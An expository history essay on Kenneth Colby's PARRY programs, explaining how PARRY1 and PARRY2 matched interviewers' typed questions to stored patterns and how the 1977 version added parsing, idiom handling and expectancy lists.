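# PARRY2: Kenneth Colby's Pattern-Matching Approach to Understanding Conversation

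## Why Colby turned away from full parsing, 1971 to 1973

PARRY was a computer program that played a paranoid patient in a psychiatric interview. Kenneth Mark Colby, an American psychiatrist, built it with students and colleagues at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Psychiatrists interviewed it by teletype, a typewriter-like machine that sends and prints text over a line. The first version, PARRY1, dates from 1971. By 1974 the group had a redesigned successor, PARRY2, which Colby continued to develop after moving to the University of California, Los Angeles, that year. Much of the redesign addressed PARRY1's frequent failure to understand what the interviewer had typed.

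Colby had practiced psychoanalysis for years and had come to think that it produced no reliable data. According to the University of California's memorial notice, *Kenneth Mark Colby*, he described clinical reports as mixtures of "facts, fabulations, and fictives", and nobody could tell how they related to what had happened in the treatment room. A simulation was easier to check, because other people could interview it and compare its answers with a patient's. *Artificial Paranoia* (Colby, Weber and Hilf, 1971) made that comparison the test of its theory, counting the simulation as a success if psychiatrists could not tell its side of an interview from a paranoid patient's. According to the memorial notice, judges in the early 1970s did no better than chance.

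Paranoia suited a test conducted by teletype because psychiatrists diagnosed it mainly from what the patient said, and studies had found that they agreed 80 to 95 percent of the time on who was paranoid. The setting was a diagnostic interview, a first conversation of 20 to 60 minutes in which the doctor gathers facts.

The patient was a fictional man named Frank Smith, who was 28, single and living alone. In the 1971 version of his story he was a post office clerk, and in a later version he was a stock clerk. He bet on horses, accused a bookie of not paying up, and attacked the man. Afterwards it occurred to him that bookies pay the underworld for protection. He came to believe the Mafia was out to get him, and he hinted at this to any interviewer who might be safe to tell.

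PARRY1 tracked Frank's fear, anger and mistrust on scales from 0 to 20. A threat or insult raised a level by a set fraction of the gap between it and 20. If the fraction were one half, a first insult would raise anger from 0 to 10 and a second from 10 to 15. After each exchange anger fell by 1, fear by 0.3 and mistrust by only 0.05. The 1971 paper describes the values as somewhat arbitrary. When fear or anger was high, the program did not have to work out what the doctor had asked. If frightened, it answered a question by asking suspiciously why he wanted to know, and if angry, it ignored his statement and attacked him.

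### Two ways to read a sentence

A parser is a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Given the question "Where do you work?", it looks up all four words in its dictionary and labels them as question word, auxiliary verb, pronoun and verb. It then uses the rules of a grammar to assemble them into a structure in which "you" is the subject of "work" and "where" refers to the place being asked about. In full parsing, the program must place every word in that structure before it can extract any meaning.

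A pattern-matcher compares the input with a list of word sequences whose meanings a programmer has already supplied. If the input matches WHERE DO YOU WORK, the program treats it as a question about the patient's job.

If the interviewer types "Well, where do you work nowadays?" and "nowadays" is missing from the dictionary, a strict parser can't parse the question. The pattern-matcher can ignore "well" and "nowadays" and still find a match, but it will sometimes ignore a word that matters.

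### What PARRY1 got wrong

PARRY1 had no parser. It scanned the input for key words in a fixed order, starting with any suggestion that the patient was mentally ill, then the Mafia, then sensitive subjects such as sex or religion, then topics like the police that could lead the conversation to the Mafia. It also checked for remarks about how doctor and patient felt toward each other. It checked for ordinary questions last, by looking for "you" or "your" together with a word for something the patient is, does or has.

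Colby and Parkison (1974) later described the strengths and weaknesses of this method in *Pattern-Matching Rules for the Recognition of Natural Language Dialogue Expressions*. "Where do you work?", "What is your occupation?" and "What do you do for a living?" all contain a job word plus "you" or "your", so PARRY1 correctly treated them as one question. Conveniently, it did not have to determine whether "work" was a noun or a verb. But it also ignored word order, so it mistook "Does your father's car work?" and "How did things work out for you?" for questions about Frank's job because they too contain "work" and "your" or "you".

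The 1971 program mostly ignored word order, but it used it for remarks about feelings between doctor and patient, where it had to determine who was afraid of whom. For questions about the patient's life, the programmers relied on a cruder safeguard. They listed topics that have properties of their own, such as "parents", before topics that are only properties, such as "residence", so that the program would not treat "Where do your parents live?" as "Where do you live?"

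The safeguard sometimes failed. In *Idiolectic Language-Analysis for Understanding Doctor-Patient Dialogues*, Enea, Colby and Moravec (1973) gave the example of a doctor who asked PARRY1 "How old is your mother?" and got the answer "Twenty-eight", which was Frank's own age. They also reported that the program recognized no concepts in about 30 percent of sentences and only some of the concepts in a somewhat larger share, so it completely recognized fewer than four sentences in ten. They did not say how many sentences the studies covered, so the figures are best read as rough.

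PARRY1 still gave suitable replies to many sentences it only partly recognized, partly because it was simulating a paranoid patient. When it found nothing it could answer, it returned to its delusions. In one of the 1971 sample interviews, the doctor asks what the Mafia has against Frank, and the program replies, "They are out to get me." According to the commentary by Colby and colleagues, the program had found no specific answer to the question and had simply produced the next delusion in its sequence. The reply still reads like an answer, and a reader would attribute it to the rigidity of a paranoid mind. A sensible-looking reply from PARRY1 is therefore weak evidence that it had understood anything, and an interviewer's favorable impression is not much stronger evidence.

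Changing the subject, as patients do, works only when the program detects that it has not understood. Colby's group called this "ununderstanding", as distinct from misunderstanding, in which the program recognizes the wrong thing and answers confidently. An answer like "Twenty-eight" is then hard to explain away as a symptom. Colby's group had already worried in 1971 that a yes, a no or an evasion in reply to an unrecognized question might mislead a doctor on a point that mattered to the diagnosis. Colby and Parkison concluded that ignoring word order caused too many misunderstandings, and they abandoned that approach.

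### The case against parsers

Colby's group decided against full parsing and explained why at a conference in 1973. Adding grammar was the natural remedy, since the trouble came from ignoring it, and the most admired programs in the field used it. William Woods had developed a well-known parsing method, and Terry Winograd's program could discuss a small world of toy objects with its user. The February 1973 draft of the group's paper lists Horace Enea, Colby, and Hans Moravec, who later became known for his work on robots. The published version lists only Enea and Colby (1973).

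Colby and his colleagues granted that parsers did well on carefully edited text or with small dictionaries, but interviews are unedited and require a large dictionary. People use slang and stock phrases, leave words out, and add fillers. A conventional parser, they wrote, may halt at a word that is not in its dictionary, and it has trouble with slips that a listener would hardly notice, such as "Do you want to get out of from the hospital?"

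Their second complaint was that a parser is a tight conjunction of tests, so a sentence must pass every one. Programmers add tests to keep out wrong readings, but each new test also keeps out some sentences that a person would have understood. Enea and colleagues compared the result to a finer and finer filter. If a sentence has a 95 percent chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only about a 60 percent chance of passing them all. They wanted a loose disjunction, in which a sentence could match any one of many patterns.

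Parsers that worked from syntax alone could also fail by producing too many interpretations, which Colby called a "cancerous proliferation" in a draft book chapter, *Language-Recognition Processes for Understanding Dialogues in Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (1974). To choose among the interpretations, parser builders labeled words with semantic features, such as "physical object" or "location", and wrote rules about which features each verb accepts.

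The third complaint concerned those features. The 1973 draft describes the problem with an unnamed noun, but "table" can serve as an example. If the programmer labels "table" as a physical object, the program accepts "She bought the table". Then someone types "She left the table", where the table is a place, so the programmer adds "location" to the entry. The program now accepts "table" as the object of every verb that takes a location, including "She inhabits the table". The programmer can invent a special feature for tables, but features were useful only because they covered whole classes of words. Each repair can cause errors elsewhere that nobody notices until later. Enea and colleagues thought it difficult to keep such a dictionary consistent beyond 500 words with several senses each. In 1981, Colby recalled that the group's own system had become unworkable at 500 words and 60 features.

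These complaints are not equally strong. Halting at an unknown word is the parser writer's choice, not a requirement of grammar. Colby's group may have partly recognized this, since they changed their description of the conventional parser from "simply halts" in a January 1973 draft to "may simply halt" in the February draft. The filter argument is better, though it counts against any system that insists on passing every test, grammatical or not. The argument about features seems to me the best of the three, but it rests on one group's experience of maintaining a dictionary, and a different group might have organized its dictionary better. The 1973 draft also doesn't report running a parser on PARRY's interviews and comparing its number of failures with PARRY1's.

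They rejected the requirement that a program account for every word before it can reply, but they still wanted to use grammar and keep the parts of parsers that worked, such as the detection of embedded clauses. The abstract by Enea and Colby describes a programming language, built on rewrite rules, that was intended to merge pattern-matching with the analysis of phrases.

### How much of a sentence does a listener need?

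Dropping that requirement is safe only if the words a program skips usually do not matter. Enea and colleagues argued that they usually do not, because ordinary language is redundant, meaning that it uses more words than its message needs. They claimed that readers can recover the message of a written text with up to five sixths of it distorted or deleted. Spoken English is at least 50 percent redundant, so listeners get the gist when half the words are garbled. A speed reader looks at only a small share of the words on a page.

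These numbers had little support. The January draft of *Context-Sensitive Language-Recognition for Idiolectic Computer Understanding of Teletyped Natural Language Dialogues* (Colby, Enea and Moravec, 1973) has a note after them from the writers to themselves: "Give further experimental evidence here". By February the note was gone, but no evidence had been added.

Even if the figures are right, they describe people, who repair a damaged sentence with everything they know about English and about the situation. A program with a list of patterns has much less knowledge to draw on. It also matters which words are missing. Removing "mother" from "How old is your mother?" leaves four fifths of the words but no way to tell whose age the speaker is asking about. In his 1974 chapter, Colby cites a study of telephone conversations in which 737 words made up 96 percent of the talk, but concedes that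 the result may be "ruinous" to the conversation if the other 4 percent contains important words the program does not know.

The narrow range of psychiatric interviews gave Colby more reason for hope. His group counted the vocabulary of 53 teletyped interviews conducted by psychiatrists and found only 721 different words. Doctors ask standard questions in standard ways, and the 1973 draft notes that subjects such as Newton's laws rarely come up. A program with a few thousand well-chosen words could therefore be expected to recognize most of the important ones, provided it could continue when it encountered a word it didn't know. This argument depends mainly on the narrowness of the subject, so it would not apply unchanged to a program that had to discuss any topic.

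### One patient's English

An idiolect is one person's way of using and understanding a language. Colby's 1974 chapter describes "natural language" as a loose name for many idiolects, each shaped by a person's history and interests. They overlap broadly, which is why people can talk to each other, but no two are the same. The 1973 draft applies this idea to dialogue, with the working hypothesis that each participant picks out the patterns that matter to him in the other's words and matches them against concepts he already has about the situation under discussion.

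If that is right, nobody has the complete understanding of English that a general parser aims at, and a program that imitates one person does not need it. PARRY had to understand English only as well as the worried gambler it imitated. The February draft points out that even a "full" analysis depends on its purpose, since a poet might want syllables counted and stresses marked. It would also have PARRY ignore the "well" in "Well, what is your name?", though a linguist studying hesitation would want to keep it.

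The word "bug" shows how this saved work. In an interview it might mean to annoy, an insect on the skin, or a hidden microphone. When the Mafia was under discussion and fear was high, PARRY took it to mean a microphone. That was a reasonable guess at the doctor's meaning, and it is also what a man like Frank would think of first, whatever the doctor meant. PARRY's own phrases also helped. "They are out to get me" is hard to decode word by word, because "out" has to mean "intend" and "get" has to mean "harm". But interviewers tend to repeat a patient's phrases, and a program can store its own phrases whole.

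This is a little too convenient, because if a patient may understand English in his own peculiar way, any failure of the program might pass as one of his peculiarities. Colby counted language processes as defective if they got in the way of showing the paranoid processes, and his group treated "Twenty-eight" as a plain error, not as part of Frank's idiolect. This standard is still hard to apply, because the same mistake can look like illness in one interview and like a broken program in another. A real patient with odd interests also has an ordinary command of English, which Frank lacked.

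### What counted as understanding

The February draft says what the group meant by "understanding". A system understands an utterance if it can do some or all of the following:

1. determine what the interviewer intends by it;
2. draw the common logical deductions that follow from it;
3. form an internal representation of it, so that the program can answer questions, carry out commands or add to its memory;
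4. work out what pronouns and similar words refer to;
5. deduce its tone, for example whether it is hostile or insulting;
6. classify it as a question, a rejoinder, a command and so on.

Suppose Frank has just described the Mafia's plans for him, and the doctor types "Do you expect me to believe that?" Understanding this means recognizing that "that" refers to the story about the Mafia, that the doctor doubts it, that the tone is unfriendly, and that the sentence is a challenge in the form of a question. None of the six items requires the grammatical structure of the sentence. A program could satisfy the list by any method, and the group needed that freedom if its program was going to skip words.

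The phrase "some or all" is too loose. Read strictly, it counts a program as understanding even if it can only tell questions from commands. Colby's chapter from a year later is stricter, keeping three abilities as practical measures: forming a conceptualization that lets the program answer questions and carry out commands, determining the interviewer's intention, and finding what pronouns and other expected references refer to. PARRY1 failed the first measure on "How old is your mother?" because it represented the question as being about the wrong person.

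The 1973 drafts contain two different claims. One is that people understand speech by picking out significant patterns and matching them to what they already believe. The other is an engineering claim that a program can keep up a useful interview without analyzing every word. The February draft conflates the two from its opening lines, where it suggests that machines do badly with language because they do not sufficiently simulate what humans do.

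The January draft had made the claim about people more directly. Colby and colleagues found it "hardly credible", on intuitive grounds, that parsers model the mechanisms people use, and quoted the linguist Noam Chomsky in support. Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge of a language that a grammar describes, from performance, what speakers do with it, and thought it absurd to treat a model of competence as a model of performance. That is a good reason not to read the steps of a grammar as steps in a speaker's head, but it does not show that listeners manage without grammatical knowledge. The February draft leaves the passage out.

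By July 1974 Colby and Parkison had stepped back from their claim about how people process language. They still found it implausible that people carry complete grammars of Chomsky's kind, but they said their problem was to design an algorithm, not to propose testable hypotheses about people. The algorithm's replies, read alongside the interviewer's questions, had to strike judges as similar to those of paranoid patients. This was the wiser position, because a program could get through an interview without full parsing even if people parse every sentence in full, and we would learn little from its success about how people listen. The group now needed a matcher that could skip words as freely as PARRY1 had but, unlike PARRY1, always keep track of their order.

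## How PARRY2 matched sentences to stored patterns, 1973 to 1974

Colby's group first tried to build such a matcher with its own programming language, which it described in the 1973 conference paper. A program in this language is a set of rewrite rules. Each rule has a decomposition pattern, which takes the input apart, and a recomposition pattern, which builds the output. Enea and colleagues' simplest example turns "How are you?" into "Very well and you?" If the input differs by even one word, the rule does not apply and the program tries another rule.

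A rule made only of fixed words matches a single sentence, so the language also has variables. In the rule HOW IS :X → I HAVEN'T SEEN :X, LATELY, the variable :X matches the third word, so "How is Ann" gets the reply "I haven't seen Ann, lately". A variable written with two colons can match several words or none, so one rule can answer both "Where did Ann go" and "Where did the carpenter go".

When two rules fit the same input, the program chooses the more specific one. It compares the rules from left to right and counts a fixed word as more specific than a variable. Suppose one rule answers I SEE :X with "So what?" and another answers I SEE ANN with "Wow!" The sentence "I see Ann" fits both rules, so the program replies "Wow!" The sentence "I see stars" fits only the first, so it replies "So what?" A programmer can therefore add a rule about Ann without finding the general rule and placing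 the new one ahead of it.

Enea and colleagues hoped that new rules would hardly affect old ones. Automatic ordering helps, but the resulting order may not be what the programmer intended. Given the rules I SEE :X and :X SEE ANN, the program would apply the first to "I see Ann" because that rule starts with a fixed word, even if the programmer had written the second especially for Ann.

Rules could also call other rules, and the group used this to handle grammar. One rule built a prepositional phrase from a preposition and a noun phrase, so "in Palo Alto" became a labeled structure containing the town. But the group used grammar only where it helped. Taken literally, "Could you tell me your name?" is a question about whether the patient is able to say his name. The group instead treated "could you tell me", "would you tell me" and "please tell me" as question introducers, which the program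 deleted. If a noun phrase such as "your name" was left, another rule turned it into a question about what that thing was.

The possible ways of leading into a question like this may be unlimited, but the group found only about six in its recorded dialogues and wrote rules for those. Martin Frost, a graduate student at Stanford, wrote a program that extracted every use of a chosen word with the words around it, so the others could see how interviewers used it. When a new wording turned up, the group added a rule. Once it had enough similar rules to see what they had in common, it replaced them with a general one. This approach let the group start processing interviews long before anyone had a complete analysis of English, but the program's coverage depended on which interviews the group had.

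### The four steps of 1974

By the end of 1973 the plan had changed. In *An Algorithm Which Characterizes Natural Language Dialogue Expressions*, Colby and Parkison (1973) outlined a procedure that keeps only dictionary words, replaces them with synonyms and then cuts the sentence into segments. They completed the work with Bill Faught and issued it as Stanford memo AIM-234, dated June 1974. A journal published it that September (Colby, Parkison and Faught, 1974).

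PARRY2 had one module to recognize the input and another to respond. The recognizer no longer built nested grammatical structures. It worked in four steps:

1. Look up each word and replace it with a standard synonym.
2. Cut the sentence into segments.
3. Match each segment to a stored "simple" pattern.
4. Match the resulting list of segments to a stored "compound" pattern.

Every step except the second discards whatever it cannot identify. The remaining words must be in the same order as in the stored pattern, which PARRY1 mostly did not require. Each stored pattern points to a response function, which determines how the program handles that kind of input.

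### Looking up the words

Given the question "What is your current occupation?", the program looks up "current" and does not find it. It then checks whether the word ends in one of about thirty common suffixes. "Current" ends in NT, which is on the list because people type "dont" and "cant" without the apostrophe. The program removes those letters, looks up "curre", fails again and drops the word. It also drops the question mark, because it recognizes questions by their word order. That leaves WHAT IS YOUR OCCUPATION. The dictionary replaces "is" with BE, "your" with YOU and "occupation" with JOB, and the result is (WHAT BE YOU JOB). If that pattern is in the store, the match is exact, and the response function for questions about the patient's job runs.

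Dropping the question mark has a price. The program treats "You gamble?" in the same way as "You gamble."

One of the 1973 rules added an unknown word to the dictionary as a verb if it stood between "I" and "you". The 1974 program made no such guesses. Its dictionary held only words that occurred in at least one pattern, so a missing word could not have helped to match anything.

The program replaced many different words with a single synonym. Brandy, gin and rum all became BEER, while poker, dice and the lottery became BET. "Bananas" and "Bonanno" shared an entry, presumably because the Mafia boss Joseph Bonanno was known as Joe Bananas. These groupings reflected the patient's idiolect and greatly reduced the number of patterns needed, but they also erased distinctions that other speakers would want. "Idiot", "fat" and "poor" all became BAD, so if a doctor asked whether the patient's parents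 were poor, the program would treat the question as asking whether they were bad.

The program replaced some phrases as a unit. It changed "for a living" to "for job" and "place of birth" to "birthplace". The second change also stopped the next step from splitting the phrase at "of".

Typing errors needed separate treatment, since a misspelled word would otherwise disappear as unknown. Colby's group had thousands of interviews with earlier versions of the program, partly because people could reach PARRY1 over the ARPA network, a forerunner of the internet. It put common misspellings such as "yuu" straight into the dictionary. For the rest, the program checked for five kinds of slip:

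- a doubled letter;
- an extra letter;
- a wrong character where the typist had forgotten to hold the shift key for an apostrophe;
- a neighboring key, for eight pairs of letters such as N and M;
- two letters in the wrong order.

For the first three kinds of error, the program deleted each character in turn until it found a word it knew. It also swapped neighboring letters, which turned "beleive" into "believe". In the sample interview that Colby and colleagues published, the doctor mistyped "hospital" as "hsopital" and the program read it correctly. A missing letter is not on the list, so the program would recognize "hospial" only if somebody had already put that misspelling in the dictionary.

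Respelling can also turn a correct word into a different one. If the dictionary had "gun" but not "gum", the N and M rule would change a question about chewing gum into one about guns. The group added a class of words to the dictionary that carried no meaning for PARRY2, such as "just" and "general", partly so that the program would not try to respell them.

### Cutting the sentence into segments

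PARRY1 had treated the whole input as one unit. If it recognized two words out of eight, it had to guess the sentence's topic from those two. PARRY2 split the input into shorter units, using a method the group adapted from Yorick Wilks's work on machine translation. It split before words on a fixed list, which included prepositions, conjunctions and question words. "Why are you in the hospital?" became ((WHY BE YOU) (IN HOSPITAL)). It also split after certain verbs, such as "think", "believe" and "suppose", where English speakers often leave out "that". "I think you are afraid" became ((I THINK) (YOU BE AFRAID)).

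A list of words can find prepositional phrases and embedded clauses roughly as a parser does, but it does not work out how the pieces fit together. Interviewers rarely typed sentences that broke into more than three or four segments, and most segments had one to four words.

Segmenting removes one of PARRY1's errors. PARRY1 mistook "How did things work out for you?" for a question about the patient's job because the sentence contains both "work" and "you". PARRY2 puts these two words in separate segments because "out" and "for" are on its list of cutting words.

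Splitting sentences into segments also lets the program reuse patterns. In the sample interview, the doctor asks, "Are you having any difficulty with your memory?" Because "with" starts a new segment, the program can use the same pattern for "Are you having any difficulty" whatever complaint the doctor names next.

### Matching with one word missing

Before looking for a match, the program removes any "not" from the segment and records that the input was negative. Some patterns have a pointer to a pattern with the opposite meaning. If "I do not trust you" matches the pattern for trust, the program follows the pointer to I MISTRUST YOU. This method would fail on a sentence like "he gave me not one but two messages", but no interviewer had typed one, and Colby and colleagues saw "no need to scratch where it doesn't itch". The program also replaces a pronoun such as "them" with the response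 module's interpretation of it.

It then looks for an exact match. If there is none, it tries what the paper calls a fuzzy match, leaving out one element at a time. "What is your main problem?" arrives at this stage as (WHAT BE YOU MAIN PROBLEM). If no stored pattern has those five elements, the program tries these in turn:

1. BE YOU MAIN PROBLEM, without WHAT
2. WHAT YOU MAIN PROBLEM, without BE
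3. WHAT BE MAIN PROBLEM, without YOU
4. WHAT BE YOU PROBLEM, without MAIN

The fourth is in the store, so the program stops and never tries the version without PROBLEM. Unlike "current" in the earlier example, "main" is in the dictionary, and the program ignores it only because it does not fit the stored pattern. A word ignored in one sentence may matter in another, as "well" means nothing in "Well, are you?" but is the point of "Are you well?" Because the program tries the full segment first, it can drop the word in the first sentence and keep it in the second.

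If a segment has *n* elements, *n* − 1 of them must match a stored pattern in the right order. Colby and colleagues called this a probability threshold that depends on the length of the segment, although the program calculates no probability. The share of elements that must match rises with length, from 50 percent for two elements to 67 percent for three, 75 percent for four and 80 percent for five.

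The rule is therefore loosest for short segments, which give the program the least information. Suppose the store contains MAFIA as a pattern by itself but neither AGAINST MAFIA nor FOR MAFIA. Both phrases then match MAFIA, although a man who testifies against the Mafia is in a very different position from one who works for it. When only one word is left, the requirement of fixed order has no effect, and the program is spotting keywords as PARRY1 did. The group recognized that short segments were a problem and gave this as its reason for never dropping more than one element.

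The rule also counts only the words that reach this stage. If a typist uses six words that are not in the dictionary, the program has already removed them, and the remaining words can still count as a perfect match.

### Putting the segments back together

If the program has recognized more than one segment, it removes those it treats as meaningless, such as HELLO and I THINK, and compares the remaining list with its compound patterns (called "complex" patterns in the published article). If the list does not match exactly, the program leaves out one segment at a time, just as it left out words. For example, "How do you come to be in the hospital?" becomes ((HOW DO YOU COME) (TO BE) (IN HOSPITAL)), which matches a stored pattern when TO BE is left out.

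If there is still no match, the response functions select a reply without an interpretation of what the doctor meant. PARRY2 might ask the doctor a question, continue the current topic or bring up a new one.

The published article and Colby and Parkison's draft of July 1974 both give the system's size as about 1,900 dictionary entries, 1,700 simple patterns and 500 compound patterns. The simple patterns can form almost three million ordered pairs, so 500 compound patterns can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Most of those pairs would make no sense in an interview, but the program must still often have depended on leaving a segment out.

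Recognition took less than a second on a PDP-10, a large computer that many people at the laboratory used at the same time. The method takes little computation because it never compares rival interpretations of a sentence. If a five-element segment has no exact match, the program makes at most five more attempts to match it.

### Adding patterns

In PARRY1 the patterns were scattered through the program's procedures, and a programmer could spend a long time finding out whether a given pattern was there. PARRY2 kept its patterns together in its database, which made it much easier to add new ones.

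A human operator read the interviews and judged where the program had failed to match an input or had matched the wrong pattern. The program could then automatically add a pattern for that input to the database. If the new wording meant the same as an existing pattern, the operator had to supply the name of the response function for that pattern. An operator who had forgotten the name could rephrase the input until PARRY2 recognized it, and the program would then display the name. For instance, to make PARRY2 recognize a new way of asking about work, the operator could type "What is your job?" and attach the new wording to the function whose name appeared.

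Colby and colleagues called this a "limited" ability to learn. They wrote that it was not learning in the ordinary sense, because a person was transferring his own knowledge to the database. The program did not detect its mistakes or infer what the unfamiliar sentence meant. It also did not generalize from the examples. The group had done that by hand in 1973, when they replaced several similar rules with one. Each new pattern matched only its own wording and the near variants that fuzzy matching allowed.

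### Errors the design permits

Colby and colleagues acknowledged that the program occasionally mistook an unknown topic for a familiar one. If the doctor asks, "What is your landlord's occupation?" and "landlord" is not in the dictionary, the program removes the 's, fails to find "landlord" and drops it, just as it dropped "current" from "current occupation". This leaves (WHAT BE YOU JOB), a perfect match, so the patient describes his own job. The response module receives the same pointer as it would for a question about the patient's job, so the pointer does not reveal the mistake.

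Even when PARRY2 knows every word and keeps the words in order, it can answer the wrong question if nobody has stored the right pattern. By the published rules, "How old is your mother?" becomes (HOW OLD BE YOU MOTHER). If the program has no stored pattern for the mother's age, it starts leaving words out. Its second attempt is HOW BE YOU MOTHER, which may get an answer about her health. If that pattern is missing too, the fifth attempt is HOW OLD BE YOU, and the program answers "Twenty-eight", as PARRY1 did.

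The sample interview has milder cases. When the doctor asks whether the patient has ever heard voices "that other people don't seem to hear", the program ignores everything from "that" onward and denies hearing voices. This is a good answer because a psychiatrist who asks about voices nearly always means hallucinations, so the clause adds little. Ignoring such clauses usually works, according to the commentary on the interview. It would, however, lose the important part of a question about "the voices that you hear on the radio".

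Later the doctor says he is willing to believe the patient if the patient offers some evidence. PARRY2 recognizes the reassurance but not the condition, and answers, "I see." The doctor then asks directly what evidence there is that the Mafia "has it in for" the patient, and PARRY2 replies that the Mafia controls the bookies.

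## How the 1977 program combined pattern-matching with parsing

Several of these mistakes arose because PARRY2 had no record of how the pieces of a sentence related to one another. By 1977 the group had added some parsing. *Conversational language comprehension using integrated pattern matching and parsing* (Parkison, Colby and Faught, 1977) addressed two problems of ordinary conversation. People use idioms and other set phrases whose meaning does not follow from the separate words, and they leave much of what they mean ambiguous or unsaid because the listener shares the context. The program handled both problems in a series of stages, most of which used pattern matching and a few of which used parsing.

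Roger Parkison, a research assistant at Stanford, designed the parser and wrote a thesis on it in 1980. Colby (1981) described the parser in *Modeling a paranoid mind* after Parkison had finished, so some details may be later than 1977. *Motivation and Intensionality in a Computer Simulation Model* (Faught, 1977), a thesis on the part of the program that chose the replies, gave the program a new name, PARRY3. A programmer who rebuilt PARRY2 explains in the forum thread *PARRY parries again* that the Stanford archive holding PARRY2 does not have PARRY3 because the group developed it on a different computer.

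### Standard words and idioms

As in 1974, the program first replaces words with standard synonyms. Its thesaurus works with word stems, the parts of words that stay the same when their endings change, so "attend" and "attended" need only one entry.

The program then looks for idioms and replaces each one as a unit. For instance, KICK THE BUCKET becomes DIE. A parser alone would correctly identify "kick" as the verb and "the bucket" as its object, but this wouldn't show that the phrase refers to a death. After the replacement, "Did your father kick the bucket?" is a plain question about whether his father died.

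PARRY2 had already swapped a few phrases in this way, such as "place of birth" for "birthplace". Both versions can misread an idiom that is meant literally. If a janitor really kicked a bucket, for example, the program would conclude that he had died. This is a reasonable risk in a psychiatric interview, because doctors seldom mean such phrases literally.

### Growing outward from known words

Parkison's parser starts from words it recognizes, wherever they appear in the input, and works outward from each one, joining neighboring words into phrases and phrases into clauses. This method, usually called island growing, can work around input that it cannot interpret, whereas a parser that works from left to right may get stuck there.

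In 1973, Colby's group had argued against parsers using the faulty question "Do you want to get out of from the hospital?" A parser of this kind can build "do you want to get out" starting from "want", and "from the hospital" starting from "hospital". The stray "of" may prevent it from joining the two phrases, but together they are enough for the later stages to identify the question. A strict parser would reject the whole sentence and pass no phrases on.

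Parkison's parser could use grammar without stopping at unexpected input, but the fragments it produced can mislead. If a doctor types "I rather doubt that you are sick" and the parser fails to connect the two clauses, one of the fragments is "you are sick", the opposite of the doctor's opinion. PARRY2 ran a similar risk whenever it left out a segment. Parsing reduces this risk when it joins the clauses, but when it fails, the program faces roughly the same risk as it did in 1974.

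### From many wordings to one concept

Grammar helps most when word order is misleading. In Frank's story, he attacked a bookie. Suppose a doctor gets this backwards and asks, "Were you attacked by the bookie?" PARRY2 would probably cut the question before "by" and reduce the first segment to (BE YOU ATTACK), which could be a fuzzy match for YOU ATTACK. Keeping the words in order would not have helped, because the victim comes first in a passive sentence.

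The later program converts passive sentences to active ones, so "Were you attacked by the bookie?" takes the same form as "Did the bookie attack you?" and a programmer needs to store only one pattern for both. The conversion requires some grammatical analysis, because the program has to find the verb, the subject and the phrase that names the attacker. The word "by" does not always introduce the attacker. "Were you attacked by the racetrack?" is presumably a question about where the attack happened, but a careless conversion would treat the racetrack as the attacker.

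After these stages, the program compares what is left with its concept patterns, simplified sentence forms that each stand for many wordings of one idea. Each pattern has a meaning pointer, a label that the parser passes to the part of the program that chooses a reply.

In Colby's account, the program reduces "Could you tell me how far you went to school?" to YOU ATTEND SCHOOL, which has the meaning pointer MY-EDUCATION. It drops "Could you tell me", as the 1973 rules did. It changes "went to school" to ATTEND SCHOOL because the doctor is not asking about a journey. The last step also switches from the doctor's point of view to the patient's, so the label for his schooling begins with MY.

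The pattern YOU ATTEND SCHOOL leaves out "how far". The doctor wanted to know what level Frank had reached when he left school, but the same pattern would also fit a question about whether he went at all. Whether this matters depends on the stored reply. A reply that gives the last grade he finished answers both questions, but it would be a strange answer to "Did you like going to school?", if the program reduced that question to the same pattern. Letting one pattern stand for many wordings loses such distinctions, and parsing does not prevent this. A parser may establish that "how far" belongs with "went", but that helps only if a later stage can represent those words.

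A bare pattern also shows who did what only by word order. Moore (1983), in *Using an analytic psychological method to aid dialogue understanding*, based another dialogue program on some of PARRY's parsing ideas and added a case system for verbs. The case system labels each participant's role in an action, such as the one who acts or the one acted upon.

By 1981 Colby reported about 4,500 word stems, 700 idioms and 2,000 concept patterns. The parser took about half a second per sentence. PARRY2 in 1974 had about 1,900 dictionary entries and 2,200 simple and compound patterns. The vocabulary had more than doubled, while the number of patterns had stayed level or fallen slightly. This comparison is rough because the two sets of figures cover somewhat different things, but the earlier stages would have this effect if they were removing differences in wording that had each needed a separate pattern.

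Parsing mainly added to the 1974 design a way of relating the pieces of a sentence before the program looked them up. The program still got from a sentence to its meaning in the same way. Somebody had to think of YOU ATTEND SCHOOL, store it and attach a label to it. Without that entry, the program could not have found the meaning of the doctor's question, even with a perfect grammatical analysis.

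### What the doctor leaves out

Grammar alone cannot solve the second problem of 1977, meaning left unsaid. "Why?" is a complete question in an interview, but a parser finds only a question word in it. The group was already working on this problem before it had Parkison's parser. *The Interaction of Inferences, Affects, and Intentions, in a Model of Paranoia* (Faught, Colby and Parkison, 1974) described an expectancy list, which the program renewed with each reply. The list held the short follow-ups that the doctor might type next, each with a pointer to the full question it stood for.

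Suppose the patient has just said that he is in the Palo Alto VA hospital, a hospital for military veterans. The list would then contain entries like these:

| If the doctor types | The program treats it as |
|---|---|
| "Where?" | a question about where the hospital is |
| "Why?" | a question about why he is in the hospital |
| "How long?" | a question about how long he has been there |
| "Tell me more" | a request to hear more about the hospital |

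The recognizer first reduced different wordings of a follow-up question to one form. "How come" and "for what reason" both became WHY, so one entry covered every wording. The program then handled the short question exactly as if the doctor had typed the long version.

The recognizer used the same list to resolve pronouns such as "he", "it" and "they", replacing each with the intended person or thing before it tried to match any pattern. If the patient has just mentioned the Mafia and the doctor asks, "Why are they after you?", the program can look for a pattern about the Mafia instead of one about "they". When a word depends for its meaning on something mentioned or implied earlier, this is called anaphora, and the later program also resolves it with a list of expected referents.

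The list works because an interviewer usually follows up on what the patient has just said. It helps less when the interviewer brings up someone new because, as Faught and colleagues described it, the program's own replies set up the list. If the interviewer types "My brother is a policeman" and then "Would you talk to him?", the brother would not be on the list, and the program might take "him" to mean a bookie.

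Ellipsis is the omission of words that a listener can supply. In one of Colby's examples, the patient says, "The Mafia follows me," and the doctor asks, "Who does?" The program fills the gap from its own last sentence. It replaces "does" with "follows me" and changes "me" to "you" because the doctor is speaking, which gives "Who follows you?"

To do this, the program needs a little grammar. It must separate "the Mafia" from the rest of its sentence, keep the rest, and put "who" in front. The programmer then does not have to foresee "Who does?" as a follow-up to each sentence about somebody doing something. This is also easier than handling ellipsis in general, because the program is analyzing a sentence it produced itself, which cannot be misspelled or missing half its words.

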